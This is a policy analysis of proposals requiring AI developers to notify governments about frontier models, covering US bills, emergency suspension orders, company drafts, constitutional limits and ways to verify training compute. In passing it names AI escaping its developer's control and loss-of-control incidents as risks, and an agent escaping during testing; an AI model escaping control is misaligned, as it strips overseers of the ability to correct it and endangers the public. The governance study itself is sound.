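Companies also use unreleased models to build the next ones. In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, proposed that firms disclose how they do this. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported that the plan would give the federal government a closer look at the practice. ARI's August blueprint, *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), had called for confidential quarterly disclosures to the federal government. These disclosures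 would use figures that an auditor could check and describe how far humans still oversee automated research. Companies would report any material change within four business days.

The short deadline matters more than the quarterly one, because a quarterly report, like California's internal-use summaries, could arrive after the model's release.

It is less clear what officials could conclude from such reports. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* found existing evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting automated AI research, and warned that new data might not settle whether progress will accelerate or level off. It still considered better access to indicators valuable. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the innovation policy think tank IFP, found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation but much less understanding of the resulting speed-up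 or danger. It still considered some preparation warranted. That evidence is enough to justify a disclosure rule, which burdens companies little, but more would be needed to justify stopping them from automating their research.

In May, ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommended reviewing developers instead of individual models, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose. This approach works well for systems used internally, because a company may never release the system it uses for research.

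### Lessons from mergers and chemicals

The United States already requires advance notice of large mergers. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a merger generally worth more than about $130 million must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department. They then usually wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer. In a few per cent of deals, officials want to look further and issue a "second request" for documents, which normally extends the wait until 30 days after the companies have complied. If officials have not acted by the end of the wait, the merger can go ahead. To block it, they generally have to persuade a judge.

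The Toxic Substances Control Act, also from 1976, requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it manufactures a new chemical. The agency can extend this period by up to 90 days. For 40 years, a company could begin production if the EPA had not acted by the end of the period. In 2016, Congress required manufacturers to wait until the agency decides whether the chemical poses an unreasonable risk, which has often taken far longer than 90 days.

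Merger law is a useful model for what a notice should contain. Merging companies must hand over certain analyses of the deal's effect on competition that they prepared for their own executives. An AI law could likewise require the test reports and safety memos that Halden's executives read before approving the model. Halden would have little extra to write, and would find it harder to give officials a rosier account than the one its managers relied on.

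Chemical law has a gap that AI notice rules should avoid. A company must submit the safety data it has but generally doesn't have to run new tests before filing, so a company that has tested less has less to report. The law also exempts small quantities made for research. That exemption is reasonable for chemicals in a laboratory but is a poor precedent for AI, because a model under test may be able to reach the internet.

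The waiting periods for chemicals and mergers suit AI poorly. A chemical may stay on sale for decades, so a 90-day wait is a small part of its life. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had a successor, Fable 5.2, by November. A 90-day wait would take up more than half of that time, and a 30-day wait about a fifth. Mergers also have a single closing date, whereas developers keep changing their models, so an AI law has to define which changes need a new notice. A court can order a merged company to sell a division years later, but nobody can recall published weights. Governments therefore have a reason to act earlier with AI than with mergers, at least when a developer plans to publish the weights.

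### The American proposals

| Proposal | When officials hear | Trigger | Power to stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | Before deployment | Over 10^26 operations | Commerce could prohibit deployment after a review | Lapsed |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | During federal tests before deployment | Over 10^26 operations | No deployment without taking part | Introduced, not passed |
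| FRONTIER Act (2026) | At or before deployment; internal risks every three months | Over 10^26 operations, with extra duties for big spenders | Emergency orders of 45 and 90 days | In a House committee; a redraft reported |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Not public | The most advanced capabilities | Government could block a release | No text published by mid-September |
| Anthropic's draft | Within 72 hours of an evaluation that finds imminent danger | The most powerful models | A judge could halt a model | Circulated privately |
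| Hassabis's standards body | Up to 30 days before release | "Frontier-class" models | None at first, later a compulsory pass | Companies reportedly planning a version |

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* is the closest of these to the chemical model. It would have required developers to run a government-designed test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks and send the results to a new office in the Commerce Department. The office would have had up to 90 days to review them and could have prohibited deployment if the developer had not reduced the risks enough. Knowingly deploying a prohibited model could have meant up to ten years in prison.

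The bill banned the deployment of a model that the office had prohibited, but did not expressly require the developer to wait for the review to finish. Unless later regulations set a timetable, Halden could have filed on 14 September and released the model the next day. If the office had acted before the release, it could have delayed the model by about nine months, with 90 days each for a first review, a second review and an appeal to the Commerce Secretary. The bill lapsed at the end of the previous Congress.

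Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over materials on request, which could include code, training data and weights. Those that deployed a model without doing so would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill does not expressly require a model to pass the tests, so it would give the government access to models more than a veto over them. Congress had not passed any federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

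Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in September. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported that the bill would create a duty to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

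### The FRONTIER Act and its emergency orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the drafting of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) dates the bill to 23 July and reports five original cosponsors.

Under the bill, every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would publish a report by the time it deploys the model, and would tell the Commerce Department about a serious safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Unlike California's law, the bill counts theft of weights and loss of control as incidents even if nobody is hurt. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months, would also send summaries of the risks of using its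 models internally, every three months or on another schedule the department accepts. Birchwell, the invented new entrant that spends $300 million a year, would not have to send these summaries because it would have spent only $900 million in that time.

The strictest duties would apply to developers with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which could see unredacted records and would report at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary.

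The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. If Halden received an order on 1 September, it would proceed as follows:

1. The provisional order takes effect at once. The Secretary normally has to give Halden a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if the danger is too close.
2. Halden has until 11 September to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide. The Secretary must prove that the evidence supports the order.
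3. The provisional order expires by 16 October, 45 days after it began.
4. Before then, the Secretary can replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, to 14 January. This requires written findings, and Halden can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington.
5. The Secretary can renew the final order only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

The first two orders could therefore stop the model for up to 135 days. Breaking them could cost $10 million a day.

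The power to suspend development covers training runs, but the duty to notify does not. A large developer has to register its name, owners and contacts before developing a frontier model, but it doesn't have to report that a run has begun. The Secretary could halt Halden's training in April, but would have no regular way of learning that it was under way. A verification organisation might know, but only the biggest developers would have one. The timing is worse for open-weight models, because if Halden sends its report as it publishes the weights, even an order issued the same afternoon would come too late.

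The emergency section would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out using export controls for this purpose, as the government may have done with Anthropic's models in June 2026. But officials could argue that the clause doesn't cover lesser security concerns, which would leave them freer to act against a modest danger than a severe one.

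Under the FRONTIER Act, states could not impose new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December. By 1 December, his partnership with Trahan was under strain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits on AI systems that help build new models.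 It would override only less strict state laws, so a state could presumably add a duty to notify before training.

Bills that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, expects Frank Pallone to chair the House committee handling the FRONTIER Act. Their majorities, at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate according to Lau and colleagues, are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. President Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax, so a bill that lets the government block models may need either his agreement or many Republican votes.

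### What the companies propose

Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating a draft bill. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* adds that the risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

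Under Anthropic's proposal, independent evaluators would periodically examine AI companies and their models. An evaluator that found a model dangerous would have to alert the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its evaluation, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Anthropic đề xuất cơ chế đình chỉ các mô hình AI*. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend a model by itself. The developer could pay its evaluator, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

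The 72-hour alert covers only dangers that somebody has already found. Officials would not learn from it about a model that passed its evaluation or one still waiting for an evaluator. The Straits Times reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft is plainly weaker on the power to stop a model, because the Secretary would have to go to a judge first, while the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act at once.

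Six weeks later, in an essay of 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for considerably more. Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026) reports that he called for compulsory risk assessments of unreleased models. He also proposed letting officials stop training or deployment above certain capability thresholds if adequate safety guarantees were missing, even without having identified an immediate threat.

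Amodei also suggested an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend substantially, before a company uses a much more capable model to develop further capabilities. Halden finishes training on 30 June, so its wait would end between 29 August and 28 September. With a 90-day wait, its customers could have the model on 15 September, about two weeks before its own researchers could use it to build a successor. That order makes sense if the main danger is AI improving itself faster than people can follow, but the wait would start too late to help with an agent that escapes during a test in May.

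Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a different plan on 14 July. It proposed a standards body resembling FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. According to TechCentral, companies would at first voluntarily submit their models for up to 30 days of review before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them could become a condition of entering the US market. The rules would cover foreign and open models, though Hassabis did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers comply.

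Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that under a voluntary scheme "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". The plan also ties its timing to release, so it doesn't cover internal use. Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of 2026, but Fortune reported in August that he had stepped down as chief executive. In late September, however, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that the three companies planned to set up such a body themselves.

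### Does notice need a power behind it?

One view is that notice without power is useless, since an official who learns of a dangerous model and can't stop it has only gained a few weeks of worry. This is too strong. It depends on whether defenders can prepare within the notice period:

notice alone is enough when time to prepare ≤ time between notice and release

Companies can fix many software flaws in 30 days, so a warning about a model that is good at hacking is useful even if the release goes ahead. But a country can't develop, make and distribute a vaccine in that time, so if tests showed that a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, officials would need a way to delay its release or restrict who could use it.

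The opposite view is that any such power turns notice into licensing. A company that knows officials can block its model will wait for their approval, whatever the statute requires. The history of chemical regulation supports this worry. Companies could once proceed if regulators didn't object, but Congress changed the law to require approval. Merger law is evidence against the worry. Officials have been able to sue to block deals throughout the same period, yet most companies still close their deals after a month without official approval.

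Compulsory waiting periods can also cause far more delay than emergency orders. Suppose developers release 20 covered models a year. A 30-day wait for every model causes 600 model-days of delay, and a 90-day wait causes 1,800. An emergency order that lasts the full 135 days causes 135, so a government could issue four a year and still cause less delay than a 30-day wait for everyone. Waiting periods do have the advantage of letting officials examine a model before anyone is exposed to it. But compulsory notice 30 days before release would provide much the same opportunity without delaying companies that file on time.

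A government may also have power to act under other laws, even if the notice law grants none. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank quoted by TechCentral, warned that the export control order against Anthropic had become "a standing policy tool" against any inconvenient company. An explicit power with a written standard, an expiry date and court review would restrain the government more than the present arrangement, provided it replaced the older powers rather than adding to them.

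### Constitutional limits

A duty to notify compels speech, which raises a First Amendment question. Courts have generally let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts, following the Supreme Court's 1985 *Zauderer* decision. They are more suspicious of demands for opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. Requiring Halden to report compute, dates and test scores is therefore legally safer than requiring it to say whether its model is acceptable to society.

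Delaying a release is harder to defend if releasing a model counts as speech. In *Bernstein* (1999), an appeals court panel held that licensing the export of encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it occurs. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, which ended without a final ruling on the point. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. The argument is weaker for model weights, because people can't read them as they read code. A developer that wants to publish its weights would still have a stronger claim than one selling access through an API, which looks more like a service.

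If a court accepted that claim, it would probably look to *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case in which the Supreme Court required a short and definite delay, a prompt court decision and a burden of proof on the government. Anthropic's draft fits these conditions best because a judge decides first. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer generally couldn't go to court until a final order replaced the provisional one, although the bill leaves room for constitutional claims. The 2024 bill, with its 90-day reviews and an appeal to the Commerce Secretary, would have been the most vulnerable to a challenge.

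Limits on delegation are a smaller obstacle for federal agencies. Congress may let an official decide something if it provides an "intelligible principle" to guide the decision, and the Supreme Court again applied that test leniently in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A statute that clearly gave the Commerce Department power over AI models would also remove the main objection to the 2023 reporting rule, which relied on a law from 1950.

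Private bodies have less legal freedom to act than government agencies. In 2024 a federal appeals court found in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the government could review the decision. A body like FINRA that kept AI models off the American market would face the same legal challenge. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem because its private verifiers only refer a danger to the Secretary, who decides what to do.

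### Secrets and staff

Earlier notice is more valuable to a thief, since it describes a model that competitors don't yet know exists. Merger law exempts filings from freedom-of-information requests. The FRONTIER Act expressly does the same for verifiers' reports, but not for incident reports or internal-use summaries. Companies would have to rely on the general exemption for trade secrets to protect those. Letting attorneys general in every state opt in could also put copies in dozens of offices, each with its own security.

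The staff an agency needs depends on how long each review takes. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, about 23 new models pass 10^26 FLOP in 2027. The average number under review at any moment is the yearly number multiplied by the length of a review in years:

- 30-day reviews: 23 × 30/365 ≈ 2 models at a time
- 90-day reviews: 23 × 90/365 ≈ 6 models at a time

Releases come in clusters, so the number to handle at once would sometimes be higher than average. Two at a time seems manageable for one specialist team, but six would need several teams, and AI companies are trying to hire the same people.

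Congress has been inconsistent about funding this work. The 2024 bill authorised $50 million for its new office. The draft preceding the FRONTIER Act authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) annotates a frontier developer's blueprint from the same week, which would also have built on CAISI. The FRONTIER Act as introduced instead gives the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. It authorises no money for that office beyond fees to run the register of developers, and gives the office 180 days to write three sets of rules.

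## How would a government find out about a model that was not reported?

A government would probably learn of an unreported model when the developer released it, an employee reported it or a journalist found out. Satellite images and sales records can reveal a large group of chips, but they don't show what the chips are training. Which checks are useful also depends on whether the developer never notified the government, notified it but understated the compute, or is in a country where the law doesn't apply.

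*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware-based checks and controls by how ready they are. Those that would measure compute most directly are generally the furthest from use.

| Check | Does it exist? | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates from published details and test scores | Yes | A large understatement about a released model |
| Chip sales and trade records | Yes, with gaps; a full registry is only a proposal | Large buyers that officials don't know about |
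| Satellite images and power records | Yes | Large data centres |
| Employees' reports | Yes, with some legal protection | Anything an employee knows about |
| Independent audits | Illinois requires them from 2028 | False figures from a known developer |
| Location checks on chips | Proposed, and feasible soon | Smuggled chips |
| Tamper-resistant compute meters | Proposed, and years away | How much work each chip has done |

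### Finding a developer that never notifies

An agency looking for a developer it has never heard of could start by tracing who owns the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Chinese owners hold another 1.1 million, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s, so the untraced chips could support many such runs.

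Smuggling makes sales records less reliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a central estimate of 660,000. The range is wide largely because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and reporters had found between 10% and 80% of it, with a median of 25%, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

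Comparing records can expose missing chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud provider, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit networks, also traced diverted chips through public records and warned that its count was almost certainly too low.

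Satellite images can reveal some data centres that sales records miss, mainly by showing their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. But the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a satellite-image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size.

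The table compares that visibility with the legal thresholds, assuming 40% utilisation.

| Cluster | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Would satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | Very likely; hard to conceal |
| 10,000 H100s | 29 days | 9.5 months | Usually, unless the owner hides it |
| 1,000 H100s | 9.5 months | 8 years | Probably not |

Satellite imagery is therefore more useful for enforcing a threshold of 10^26 operations than one of 10^25, because a developer could pass the lower threshold by training for longer on a cluster too small to stand out. The 10,000-chip detection limit comes from a single public analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller clusters, but Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owner tried to conceal them.

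Electricity records have a similar weakness. A power company can easily see a constant 10-megawatt load, but a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill can draw the same load as an AI training run. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection gives false alarms.

None of this helps much with Halden, whose data centres are already known. Lee expects a single Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-sized training runs a month by the end of 2027, and an aerial photograph would not show which of them the company had reported.

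### What employees can report

Staff are the best source on an unreported run at a known company, because some of them reserved the chips or tested the model. California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing safety staff who tell the Attorney General or federal authorities about a violation of the law or a specific, substantial catastrophic danger. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Other workers must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. In Europe, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office accepts anonymous reports.

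An employee can report a violation only if the company had a legal duty that it failed to meet. A Halden engineer who told California that a large training run had started would not be reporting a violation, because SB 53 doesn't require notice of training. Telling the AI Office the same thing could reveal a missed notification. Small companies are harder to monitor through employee reports, because fewer people know what the company is doing and each of them is easier to identify as the source.

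### Checking a developer's compute figure

Suppose Birchwell, the invented new entrant, trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP but tells officials that it used 8 × 10^25, just below the American threshold. An outsider could try to estimate the true figure. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation* page, its researchers prefer to calculate training compute from model size and data rather than from hardware. They use test scores when a developer publishes too little for either calculation.

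Epoch AI gives each estimate one of three confidence ratings. Even if its central estimate for Birchwell were exactly right, the 90% range would include Birchwell's false figure at every rating:

| Rating | Margin of error | Range for a 1.5 × 10^26 estimate | Estimate needed to put the whole range above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 5 × 10^25 to 4.5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 1.5 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^27 | 10^27 |
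| Speculative | Factor of 31 | 4.8 × 10^24 to 4.7 × 10^27 | 3.1 × 10^27 |

An estimate rated speculative would have to be about six times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 before an outsider could be confident that the model was above the American threshold. GPT-4's estimate has this rating because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. An outside estimate can justify asking Birchwell questions, but it would be weak evidence for a fine.

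These estimates also depend on the model being released. Epoch AI looked for models above 10^25 FLOP whose developers disclosed little by searching public leaderboards for scores at least as high as those of models known to exceed that amount. This search would miss a model that stays inside the company, because it has no public scores. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) offers another check by estimating how much computing capacity five of the largest developers use. This can put an upper limit on what a company could have trained, but it can't show what the company did train. It also leaves out much of the market, since Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

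An auditor with access to Birchwell's records could do much better by comparing the reported total with chip logs, electricity bills and cloud invoices. But Ansari observes that none of the EU, the US or the UK has set up an independent technical way to verify compute figures. The Illinois audits won't fully close this gap, because a large company whose only covered model was just over the compute threshold could understate the model's compute and so avoid having to hire the auditor who would catch it.

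Ansari rates government inspections of data centres as ready for use. The strictest kind of audit would combine short-notice visits with continuous monitoring and destructive testing of sample chips, but auditors cannot yet do this, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

### Records kept by the chips

Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its operations, memory use and power draw. Engineers designed these counters to find faults, so a chip's owner may be able to interfere with them. A meter that resists tampering would take 18 months to four years to develop, according to estimates that Ansari cites, and about four more years to come into wide use. If chipmakers began in January 2027, officials could rely on such meters from about mid-2032 at the earliest and perhaps not until 2035, and older chips would still lack them.

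Another proposal would let an inspector check a training record. The developer would save copies of the weights at intervals during training, along with a note of the data used. The inspector would rerun a short stretch of training from one saved copy and see whether it produced the next. Researchers have not yet developed a version that is both efficient and provably secure.

Location checks are closer to use. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is within a certain distance. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The network would help find smuggled chips, but it would not reveal what they were being used to train.

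### Training spread over many sites

Chips training a model normally exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections and is easier when the chips are all in one place. Newer methods let each site work alone for many steps before sending the others a compressed summary of its changes to the model. Each site can then be smaller and use an ordinary connection, so an inspector who finds one sees only a fraction of the run.

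Large companies already train across buildings. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta has done so with 100,000 chips since it trained Llama 4. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 chips in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96% of the speed of a single site. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, April 2026) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2–5 gigabits per second. Satellites can still detect sites as large as Meta's. A notification rule can cover these runs if it adds up compute across sites, because one company is responsible for the whole run.

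Groups of strangers have also trained models together over the internet, on a much smaller scale. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the largest such pre-training run as of March 2026. Participants, who were expected to bring at least eight B200 chips each, could join and leave freely. They trained 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens:

6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

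That is about a twentieth of the European threshold and a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. But the compute used in the largest runs of this kind has grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). At that pace, the largest run would pass 10^25 FLOP in spring 2027 and 10^26 around the end of that year.

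Growth may slow before then because the organisers have to find enough chips. Folding@home is a volunteer computing project that simulates proteins. Epoch AI calculates that a network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is above the European threshold but well below the American one. Epoch AI doesn't expect training over the internet to catch up with the frontier this decade.

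The Covenant run was also public. Its participants coordinated through a blockchain, and the organisers published the weights. A regulator could easily have found the run, but might have struggled to stop it or to decide which participants had to file a notice.

A secret run across dozens of small sites would be much harder to find, though there is no public evidence that anyone has done this near 10^26 FLOP. By Epoch AI's figures, splitting a run across eight sites instead of one wastes about a third of the useful compute, and a run on 10,000 sites might need six times as much compute in total. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but thinks skilled adversaries might evade the traffic checks. Ownership records would be more useful than satellite images for finding such a run, because someone still has to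 buy the chips.

### Foreign developers and downloadable weights

A training run can involve several countries. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Malaysia's government was checking the story, according to Fortune (2025). A government enforcing a notification law in any one of these countries would have needed help from the others to obtain the records.

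A state has more power over a foreign developer that wants customers there. The EU requires such developers to appoint a representative in Europe before they offer a general-purpose model there, except for some open models that don't carry systemic risk. Any state could also bar cloud providers and model-sharing platforms on its territory from offering a large model until the developer had filed a notice. This would give foreign developers a reason to notify the state before release, but it would not force them to notify before training. It would also give the state no power over a developer that never sought customers there.

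Downloadable weights weaken even this control. According to Barnett, the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If an American platform refused to host a Chinese model, users could download it from a foreign site. A platform may also fail to recognise a modified copy, because the uploader can remove or forge the information about where it came from.

Once a model's weights are published, officials can test it without the developer's permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. Officials can then tell hospitals and power companies what to prepare for, but attackers will already have had the chance to download the model.

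### How large a fine would have to be

A developer deciding purely on cost would notify if the expected fine were larger than what it gained by staying silent:

p × F > G

Here p is the chance of detection and punishment, F is the fine and G is the gain from not reporting. F can be set at $1 million, SB 53's maximum per violation. Halden's run costs about $210 million, or $1.7 million a day. If p is 25%, the expected fine is $250,000, which is about 0.1% of the cost of the run and equal to what Halden spends on computing in three and a half hours.

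Even so, a $250,000 fine could be enough if the notice led only to paperwork. The table shows the fine needed to make silence unprofitable in two cases. In the first, notice costs the developer $100,000, a generous estimate that reuses the earlier invented figure for preparing and reading a notice. In the second, it costs $52 million because Halden's chips sit idle for 30 days. Nobody has measured detection rates for training runs, so the table's percentages come from Epoch AI's assumptions about chip smuggling.

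| Gain from silence | 10% chance of detection | 25% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding $100,000 of paperwork | $1 million | $400,000 | $125,000 |
| Avoiding a 30-day halt | $520 million | $208 million | $65 million |

A $1 million fine can therefore be enough to enforce a simple duty to notify, but not a duty that companies expect would lead to their training being stopped. Fines for several violations could add up to more, and a company caught hiding a model might also lose customers or government contracts. The European maximum, €600 million in the earlier example, would be enough in every case in the table.

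Smaller developers face much weaker penalties. SB 53's fines don't apply to Birchwell, so its expected fine would be zero even if California were certain to catch it. Under the European rules, the maximum fine for a company of its size is €15 million, so a 25% chance of detection gives an expected fine of up to €3.75 million.
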